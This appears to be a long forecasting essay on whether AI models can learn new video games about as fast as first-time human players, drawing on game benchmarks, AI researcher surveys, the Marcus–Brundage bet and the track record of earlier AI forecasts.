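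*Game2Player* gives clearer evidence about unfamiliar games. It trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 307 hours of play recorded by AI players, most of it by programs. The training gave more weight to the actions just before a player made progress, because much of any recording is waiting or wandering. The model's share of completed tasks rose from 5.2% to 15.0% on PlayerBench, whose games were not used in training.

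The training seems to have taught timing in particular. In the platform game *Give Up*, the distance of a jump depends on how long the player holds the key. An even smaller model trained in the same way set the hold time in 47% of its key presses, up from 1% before training, and its progress through the task rose from 12.3% to 92.5%.

These trained models are still much weaker than the best general ones, and they also trade quality for speed. Game2Player-9B averaged 53.1% progress on GameWorld when it reasoned before acting and 33.9% when it didn't. The most likely way to meet Alexander's forecast in real time is therefore to have a large model work out what to do while a small network or a program handles the controls.

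### Games that take hours

VideoGameBench tests whether models can finish popular games from the 1990s. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed an average of 0.48% of each game in real time and 1.6% in a lighter version that paused the game. The benchmark does not compare models with first-time human players. Finishing a game is also far too strict a standard for Alexander's forecast, because someone who plays an unfamiliar game for an evening may see only a small part of it too.

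*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) sets a still stricter standard, comparing models with human world records in nine games. The record for reaching the first badge in *Pokémon Blue* is about 40,400 frames, or 11 minutes at 60 frames per second. Claude Opus 5 took about 160,000 frames, or 44 minutes. Taking four times as long as the record is a poor result on this benchmark, but a child playing *Pokémon* for the first time could easily need an hour or two, so Opus 5 may well have met Alexander's standard. It did have the advantage that the internet is full of advice about *Pokémon*.

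The model that came closest to a record took 118% of the record time, in the platform game *SuperTux*. This result would not count for the no-practice forecast, because the model had up to 200 rounds of practice in which it could revise a complete list of button presses.

There is less evidence about whether AI keeps up with people over a whole game. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406.5 hours to finish *Pokémon*. If a first-time player needs 30 hours, the model was about 14 times slower, just outside Alexander's factor of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones keep much better notes. But *Pokémon* lets the player take as long as they like over each move, and a long real-time game would be harder.

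### "Almost certain failure"

The best-known sceptic about AI and new games is Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University. He and his colleagues wrote that if a language model plays an unfamiliar game, "the result is almost certain failure", as Popular Science reported. After updating an older game benchmark to test language models, he said in an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that they "absolutely suck".

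Togelius has worked on such tests himself. He co-wrote *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a set of arcade-style games written in a description language that lets researchers make new games quickly.

The argument is that language models learn from text, not from long sequences of game situations and actions, so they lack the experience that game designers assume human players have. NYU Tandon explains that when the models seem to succeed, it is often because someone has written software for that particular game to interpret the screen, manage the model's memory and carry out its actions. Without this software, performance drops sharply.

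This described the results fairly in early 2026, when the best models scored less than a tenth of the human median on AI GameStore, but it is no longer true of small games. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 41% of the tasks on PlayerBench, worse than people but far from almost certain failure. VISTA also weakens the point about special software, since it gave a model the same tools in every game. Some of these games were probably in the models' training data, but that cannot easily explain the whole change, because AI also learned the private ARC-AGI-3 games.

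The argument has not been refuted for large commercial games. Togelius and colleagues proposed testing an AI on the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without training it on any of them. NYU Tandon puts the playing time for each game at perhaps tens of hours, which is what a skilled person might need. The late-2026 results come instead from short tasks in browser games, usually with the clock stopped.

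Their standard is also stricter than Alexander's. Popular Science describes a reinforcement-learning system that might need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even unfamiliar game mechanics in under ten hours. Finishing a game and working out its mechanics are different achievements, but if we treat them as comparable and assume the person took eight hours, the system took less than five times as long. It would pass a test that allows ten times the human playing time but fail one that allows only the human time.

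### May the game wait?

The Manifold market's description does not specify whether the game may pause while the AI thinks. The trader who raised the question thought the game should not pause, and that the test should include multiplayer games against people. Another trader wrote in early 2026 that the latest Claude models could arguably already play random games as well as an amateur if reaction time did not matter. That claim was too optimistic, given the AI GameStore results at the time, but it would be more reasonable now.

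Alexander's tolerance for slowness does not settle this, because he allows the AI to improve ten times more slowly than a person, not to play ten times more slowly. An AI that loses its first hundred gunfights and then starts to win could meet his terms while playing in real time, perhaps by using those losses to write a program that reacts faster than it can.

Playing a shooter ordinarily means playing it in real time, and a human opponent will not wait five seconds between frames. The stricter ruling therefore seems somewhat more natural for shooters. Stopping the clock should be acceptable for a strategy game with a pause button, which first-time players use all the time.

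### What may the harness do?

Traders also disagree about how much help the software connecting the AI to the game may give. One thought that 3D games made a yes unlikely unless this software could include an aimbot, a program that aims for the player. Another would exclude any system that, like AlphaStar, connects to the game's internals instead of reading the screen.

The second objection may be too strict. The market gives programmers some days to connect the AI, and Alexander explicitly allows an API in the self-play forecast, so he probably expects the software to supply some data. *Game2Player* offers a sensible compromise by letting its programs read only what a person could see or infer from the screen, which includes the positions of visible enemies but not a face-down card.

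Aiming is a harder case, because it is most of what a beginner finds difficult in a shooter. If the model writes an aiming program after repeatedly missing, that should count as learning the game, but not if programmers supply the program in advance, since they would then be doing part of the playing.

A developer connected Claude to the online game *RuneScape* in what seemed to be a few days, and traders disagreed about how well it played. One thought it was about as good as an amateur. Another replied that Claude was only doing small jobs at the user's request, and that completing a series of quests at a normal human level would be more convincing.

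### Which games, and half of what?

The choice of catalogue may matter even more than the clock. If about half the titles on Steam are visual novels, as one trader guessed, an AI could get close to the pass mark by clicking through text. A catalogue weighted by hours played would contain far more shooters and other online games. The research benchmarks are biased too. PlayerBench, for example, excludes games that need a second player or an internet connection.

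In the table's invented example, an AI keeps up with first-time players in 80% of games that wait for the player. Among games that keep moving, it keeps up in 55% if the tester pauses them, 45% in real time with data about visible objects, and 15% in real time from the picture alone. The example also assumes that 60% of the titles in a shop wait for the player. If visual novels make up half of all titles, leaving them out reduces that share to 20%.

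| Rules | Passes among all titles | Passes without visual novels |
|---|---|---|
| The game pauses | 70% | 60% |
| Real time, with data about visible objects | 66% | 52% |
| Real time, from the picture alone | 54% | 28% |

The same AI passes comfortably under the most lenient rules and fails badly under the strictest. If all titles count, it passes even when playing in real time from the picture alone. If visual novels are excluded, whether it passes depends on what the harness is allowed to supply.

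A small sample makes the result less certain. If Alexander drew 20 games, an AI with a true success rate of 70% would succeed at more than half of them 95% of the time. With a true rate of 54%, it would do so 56% of the time, and with a true rate of 28%, 1% of the time.

"Over 50% of the time" is also ambiguous, since it may mean more than half of the games or more than half of the attempts. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as the typical first-time player at every game. It passes every game when measured against the median person, but if it plays one randomly chosen beginner at a time, it wins only about half its matches, and luck decides whether it passes. The median of ten or more people, as in AI GameStore, is a much better standard than a single opponent.

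### What this does to the forecast

The results from puzzle games supported a chance of about 85% that AI will learn new games fast enough. It must also cope with their speed, control, depth and length. If Alexander lets games pause or lets the harness supply data about visible objects, 85% seems fair for this as well, because the best models already play small games nearly as well as first-time players and have a year left to improve. If he requires AI to play in real time from the picture alone and leaves out the visual novels, 35% seems more realistic.

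Multiplying each figure by the 85% for learning gives about 72% under lenient rules and 30% under strict ones. If he is equally likely to use either set of rules, the forecast has about an even chance of coming true, a little above the market's 43% in June. Even under the strict rules, the chance is about three times the 10% he gave in 2023.

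## What AI researchers and two public opponents expected of similar tasks

AI researchers forecast something very like Alexander's no-practice test nearly seven years before he did. In the spring of 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and four colleagues asked researchers when AI would play a "randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones" about as well as a novice, after less than ten minutes of play. The researchers' combined forecast gave even odds by 2028.

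Their survey covered 32 tasks, including other games, hit songs, a school essay and a bestselling novel. Grace repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same wording. None of the surveys asked about poetry or feature films, so they can't be compared directly with most of Alexander's forecasts about art.

### Who took part

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Whom it invited |
|---|---|---|---|
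| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at five conferences and one journal |

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the first results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 results appeared in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and then in a journal article of the same title by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which also covers 2022. When a forum user asked for newer surveys in AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round should be out soon.

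Each person answered questions about only a few tasks. In 2016, only 24 people gave dates for StarCraft and 27 for the novel, while in 2023 each task got about 250 estimates. People who worked in industry, who are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems, were less likely to reply in 2023. Grace and colleagues also warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

Survey respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This standard is more lenient than Alexander's, which requires a working system by the deadline. If AI meets his no-practice forecast at the end of 2027, the task will have been feasible by the surveys' definition since about the end of 2026.

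To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates, showing the probability that the task would be feasible by each year t. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date for a task is the year in which the average probability, F, reaches 50%, which may differ from what most respondents expected. If three respondents give probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20% by 2028, the average is 50% and the published date is 2028, although two of the three think AI will probably not succeed by then. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that using the median instead of the average changed the combined curve a good deal, but the analyst had very little confidence that this was an improvement.

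### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In all three surveys, the people who gave probabilities implied later dates, although someone with settled views would answer both questions consistently.

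Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether people are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023 the surveys' broadest question asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who named years gave a 50% chance of this within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. If the chance of success is the same each year until it happens, these figures imply chances of 18% and 10% over the first five years, so the form of the question alone would nearly halve a five-year forecast.

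Wording mattered even more when the 2023 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. The combined date moved from 2047 to 2116, though a job is roughly a collection of tasks. Part of the gap may have other causes, since only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

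Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of the first two surveys, explains the responses by saying that most respondents had no settled view. Someone who builds vision software may never have thought about when AI will write a novel and has to invent an answer on the spot. If so, respondents probably use the numbers in the question as a guide to what answer is reasonable.

Alexander gave probabilities for a fixed date, a format that produces later forecasts. The format may have had little effect on him, because he had thought about AI much more than a typical respondent had about bestsellers. Any effect would have lowered his probabilities, and they do look low for cartoons and new games.

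### How the dates moved

The table gives the year in which each task had a 50% chance of being feasible. The first column of dates comes from the 2017 paper on the 2016 survey and combines the answers to both ways of asking the question. The next two come from Alexander's review. The last column compares the answers of people who named years in 2022 and 2023, excluding extreme answers.

| Task | 2016, published | 2016, Alexander's list | 2022, Alexander's list | Change by 2023, in years |
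|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 0.4 later |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | 1.6 earlier |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | 2020 | 2025 | 0.5 later |
| Match a novice at a random new game | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | 2.4 earlier |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 1.2 earlier |
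| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 | 6.1 earlier |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | 2.6 earlier |
| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | 2.4 earlier |

From 2022 to 2023, only the forecast for the novel changed by too much to put down to chance. That change was the largest for any of the 32 tasks, and the obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. The combined forecast in 2023 gave AI at least even odds of producing the imitation song by 2028, and at least even odds of doing each of the other tasks in the table within ten years.

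Many of the predicted dates moved later between 2016 and 2022. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match a novice at a random game in ten years, and respondents in 2022 still expected it to take ten. The predicted date for the typical task moved three years later. Alexander suspected that respondents chose a number of years that sounded right, such as a few for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one, and about fifty for a very hard one. People who answer that way will look prescient if AI happens to master the task when they predicted, but foolish if someone repeats the survey shortly before AI masters it.

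The 2016 forecast for the school essay was either exactly right or three years too late, depending on whose answers one counts. Alexander's list gives the expected date as 2023, the year in which he counts the task as done, and he called the first survey's accuracy "mind-boggling". But the 2016 dates on his list seem to come only from the people who named years. The published date, which uses both groups, is 2026.

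The 2022 answers look worse on either count. Respondents expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although all three judges Alexander mentions said a program called Pluribus had met that standard in 2019. Those judges also ruled that ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, met five more of the 32 milestones. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them, so the surveys are a poor guide to whether, say, songs are easier than games.

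### Did the Atari milestone arrive early?

The Atari task was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The median answers in 2016 were a 10% chance that AI could do this by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. DeepMind's Agent57, which came out in the spring of 2020, beat the testers' scores on all 57 games in the standard set. In AI Impacts' assessment that April, Grace thought it more likely than not that the task was now feasible.

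Even with such a result, she had to settle several points. Professional testers set the human scores for 49 of the games, but the source of the other eight scores was less clear. She also did not know how good the testers were, and a quick online search found higher scores for several games. The term "game-specific knowledge" was ambiguous, though Agent57 did not seem to have any under the likely meanings.

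The word "all" was the main difficulty, because there are hundreds of Atari games. Fifty of the 57 were drawn at random from 123 games that met basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode. A system that can play a random sample can probably play the rest. But researchers had been improving their methods on this sample for about eight years, so the methods might work better on it than on other games. Grace guessed that a well-resourced laboratory could still cover the remaining games within a year, which would meet the definition of "feasible".

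Alexander's 2023 list marks the same task as not yet done. He had shortened its description to beating "the best human Atari players", which is harder than beating the testers. That may explain his verdict, since the scores Grace found online suggest that Agent57 had not beaten the best people at every game. Respondents to the 2022 survey saw the original wording, but their median date was still 2027, seven years after AI had, in Grace's view, probably succeeded. They may have taken "all" literally, or they may not have followed research on Atari.

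If Grace was right, the task arrived before the date to which respondents had given only a 10% chance. That sounds like a bad miss, but well-calibrated forecasters should see about three of 32 tasks arrive that early. If the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be:

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

Grace also advised waiting for a few more results before reading much into this one. The forecast came from very few people, 19 of whom named years and 20 of whom gave probabilities. Both groups put the chance at 50% within ten years, but those who named years put it at 90% within 15 years, while the others put it at only 60% within 20.

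The twenty-minute version allows only 72,000 frames of play, and Agent57's more efficient successor needed 390 million, over five thousand times as many. A modern language model might learn in twenty minutes, but it has read about the old Atari games, and the task rules out game-specific knowledge.

### StarCraft, a new game and a bestseller

The StarCraft task was to beat the best players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar came closest in 2019, but it ranked below the best players and received data from the game instead of watching the screen. The dates forecast in 2016 and 2022 have both passed, but a task can become feasible without anyone demonstrating it, because a laboratory that has already beaten nearly everyone has little reason to spend another year trying to beat the last few players.

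The random-game task is easier than the one in Alexander's forecast because the AI only has to match a novice after ten minutes, and need not keep up as people improve. It also counts "game time", so an AI can think while the game is paused without using up its ten minutes. By late 2026, the best models did nearly as well as first-time players at small browser games that did not advance until the model acted. They had not yet done so at randomly chosen commercial games, which are hard to exclude because the task says "including difficult ones". The published 2016 forecast of 2028 still looks good, while 2032 now looks several years too late.

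Both dates were more optimistic than Alexander's forecast. Someone who in the summer of 2022 gave even odds of success by 2032, and thought it equally likely in any month until it happened, would give about 32% by the start of 2028. Alexander gave 10% a few months after the survey. The survey's easier terms account for some of this threefold gap, but probably not all of it.

For the novel, AI had to produce fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". Sales are an odd measure of writing, since a famous name can sell a weak book and a good first novel may sell very few copies. A judge has to imagine how the book would sell if readers gave it a fair chance. AI prose has beaten trained writers' work in blind comparisons, but those passages had at most 450 words, and a 90,000-word novel has to hold a reader's interest throughout. The results make the forecast of 2049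 look much too late, but they don't show that AI can write such a novel now.

The song tasks raise problems similar to those with poetry. Whether a song is "good enough to reach the US Top 40" depends on popularity. An imitation of an artist has to fool experienced listeners, so a test would need songs by that artist that the listeners had not heard.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The survey respondents had nothing to lose by being wrong. On 30 December 2024, two people who disagree about AI put money on a similar list of tasks, with almost the same deadline as Alexander's. The terms are in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

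Gary Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks below by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

| | What AI must do |
|---|---|
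| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain its characters and plot |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and answer questions about them reliably, including what the text only implies |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations |
| 4 | Master the basics of "almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
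| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| 10 | Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check |

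Tasks 7 to 9 allow only "little or no human involvement". Ten entirely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is fine. A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Its decision may take months. AI can therefore pass a task that no company has attempted, much as in Grace's surveys.

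Both men say that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence, but they disagree about how soon it will come.

Brundage expects very rapid progress by default, although he is not sure that such a pace is ideal and thinks there should be "brakes". The bet tests views he had already stated in public. Marcus drew up the tasks in 2023 and 2024, and they reflect his main complaint that language models are unreliable and make things up. Three of the ten tasks explicitly forbid making things up, which is a demanding condition even for a system that seldom errs. If a legal brief cites 30 cases and the model has a 1% chance of inventing each one, only 74% of its briefs will be free of invented cases. Marcus had bet against fast timelines before. When Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him to a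 wager in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

### What ten-to-one odds imply

If p is the probability that AI does at least eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when:

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 91%. Both men have promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. The calculation still holds if Brundage would otherwise have given the $20,000 to a charity he likes. Unless he also values the publicity or the public test of his views, he can expect to gain from the bet only if he is more than 91% sure of winning.

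The odds are much weaker evidence of Marcus's beliefs than of Brundage's. Anyone who put Brundage's chance of winning below 91% would have a reason to take Marcus's side, even if they thought Brundage would probably win. The two men warned readers in a note not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%.

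### Why eight of ten is not ten separate questions

If each task independently had an 80% chance of success, Brundage would win only 68% of the time. For him to win 91% of the time, each task, including writing prize-worthy books, would need about an 89% chance.

But the tasks are not independent, because faster progress would help with nearly all of them. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each task a 95% chance, or slow, giving each a 45% chance. Each task then has a 70% chance overall. The table compares this case with ten independent tasks at 70%. It also makes the same comparison for an average of 90%, using an 80% chance of fast progress (98% per task) and a 20% chance of slow progress (58% per task).

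| Average chance per task | Chance of at least eight, if independent | Chance of at least eight, if pace is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 51% |
| 90% | 93% | 83% |

If the tasks all depend on the same pace of AI progress, Brundage's chance of winning rises when the average task is less likely than the threshold requires, and falls when the average is well above that level. In both cases his chance moves close to the probability of fast progress, because he nearly always wins if progress is fast and seldom wins if it is slow. To be 91% sure of eight tasks, he therefore has to be about 91% sure of fast progress.

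The tasks are not equally hard. If AI fails at the prize-worthy books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, it can do at most seven tasks and Brundage loses. If the other seven were certain and each of these three had an independent 55% chance, AI would do at least one of the three 91% of the time. If AI could do either all three or none, each would need a 91% chance to give Brundage the same odds. A reader commented under the announcement that these tasks went beyond general intelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

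### The game and writing tasks in late 2026

AI has made the most visible progress on the video-game task. When the two men made their bet, no model could have learned the private ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and by November 2026 the best models scored 97% or more on them with their own memory features, which is good evidence that AI can solve "original puzzles". "Almost any" game is stricter than the majority that Alexander's market requires, and it includes fast 3D games, for which there is still little evidence. But mastering the basics within hours is a modest standard, and the judges can allow a million dollars of computing. An even chance seems fair, as it did for Alexander's version.

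The evidence on prize-worthy writing is weaker. Fine-tuned models can imitate an admired author for a page, but a Pulitzer-calibre book needs an idea worth a whole book, and non-fiction also needs research. The July 2026 film that Claude directed took its plot from a published novel, yet viewers often could not tell why anything was happening. Some of that confusion came from the video models, and a bad film can have a good script. The clips therefore can't settle whether AI can write a prize-worthy screenplay, and judges may have to read many scripts.

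The books and screenplays will probably succeed or fail together, because both depend on sustained, original storytelling and on the same judges' idea of prize quality. If both fail, Brundage needs all eight of the other tasks, including the video games. Suppose the games have an even chance, the remaining seven tasks are certain, and w is the chance that at least one of the two writing tasks succeeds. If the games and the writing are independent, his chance of winning is:

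w + 0.5(1 − w)

He reaches 91% only if w is about 82%. With a more cautious 40% for w, he would reach 70%, or less if any of the other seven is in doubt.

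## How earlier forecasts of AI milestones turned out

In 2018, Alexander gave probabilities that six AI-related events would happen by 2023. He graded these forecasts in the same Astral Codex Ten post that contains his forecasts for 2028.

| Event by 2023 | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can call a driverless taxi in one or more US cities | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
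| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| An average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, still exists | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

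Alexander's mean Brier score is 0.06, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. He did better than the mean of about 0.17 he should have expected if all six probabilities were exactly right. Every event went the way he thought more likely, which happens only about 20% of the time for six independent events with these probabilities.

Two of his rulings are debatable. Some readers thought the Phoenix taxi service covered too little of the metropolitan area, and AlphaStar beat professionals at StarCraft II but never ranked above the best players. If he had ruled against himself on both, his mean score would have been 0.23, hardly better than the score for forecasting 50% every time.

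The six events are also weak evidence of how well he judges what AI can do. Only the StarCraft forecast resembles the ones for 2028. Four of the others concern driving, where law and cost matter as much as ability, and the fifth concerns MIRI's survival, which was possible without any progress in AI.

### The rest of the 2018 list

Alexander's post gives enough detail to score all 63 of his yes-or-no forecasts. Their mean Brier score is 0.14, based on his own rulings about which came true.

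| Subject | Forecasts | Yeses implied by his probabilities | Actual yeses | Mean Brier score | His own grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.06 | A |
| World affairs | 7 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.18 | B |
| US culture | 6 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.03 | B+ |
| US politics | 13 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.22 | F |
| Economics | 8 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.18 | B− |
| Science and technology | 19 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.13 | C− |
| Existential risks | 4 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.06 | B |

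His probabilities implied that about 25 forecasts would come true, and he counted 23 that did, so his calibration was good overall. But in science and technology (mostly spaceflight, genetics and medicine), he expected far more than happened. *Five More Years* (2023), a forum post reviewing the list, also found him too optimistic about space travel and self-driving vehicles. He seems to have wrongly marked as false a 30% forecast that NASA's SLS rocket would send an Orion capsule around the Moon, which it did in late 2022.

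His worst miss was the 1% he gave to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*. That forecast's Brier score of 0.98 is nearly three times the total for all six AI forecasts. By his own figures, there was only about a 4% chance that any of the four events he put at 1% would happen, but about a 26% chance that at least one of the nine he put at 5% or lower would. The miss is therefore only a weak reason to be wary of his 2% for a studio-quality film.

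### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from larger groups answering questions that somebody else wrote. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

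The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concern AI's performance on tests and contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, so higher is better.

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
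| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results would favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but better language models helped with all four, so the real advantage is much smaller.

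Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further off on the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity, which stayed higher than either group expected. In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

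Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, with a typical score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that do not occur and quantities that change slowly, and many questions were about these. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI test scores. The median of many people's forecasts did much better than relying on one person, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

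### Experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. The second round ran from August to September 2025. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank researchers, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

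In a later round, the panel forecast how quickly AI would improve at software tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

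Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. Their median date for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at the same success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) had already found little difference between experts and superforecasters, but a large one between experts and the public. Superforecasters may therefore no longer underestimate AI as much as they did in 2022, which matters to anyone adjusting an old superforecaster estimate.

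### Forecasts for a single year

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on what AI would do by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), and OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, during that time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column below shows the actual increase divided by the increase the median respondent expected, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

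| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
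| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The respondents forecast most test scores well one year ahead. Of the tests, they were furthest off on Cybench, where some had not extended the existing trend and others thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

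Their revenue forecast was much worse, partly because the survey based its starting figure on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI points out that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and tripling was at the high end of what respondents expected. This is surprising because half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were probably more inclined than most groups to expect rapid growth.

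Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting independently, and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, giving these forecasts a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category.

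*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very fast progress, instead overestimated how quickly capabilities would improve. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might become superhuman within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that its measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also reported that OpenAI's revenue rate had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

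Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, made the same two errors. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and far too low for revenue.

Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026 about AI's abilities in games, films, mathematics and organising events. She gave five easier tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20% each. She reports in *Hurtling through 2026* that by mid-August AI had beaten *Pokémon*, solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a simple visual novel. She also counted the harder mathematics task as done in spirit. AI had not organised a wedding, and no one had found a convincing four-minute film, with two characters and a plot, made by a model from one paragraph. She thought such a film would come by the end of the year.

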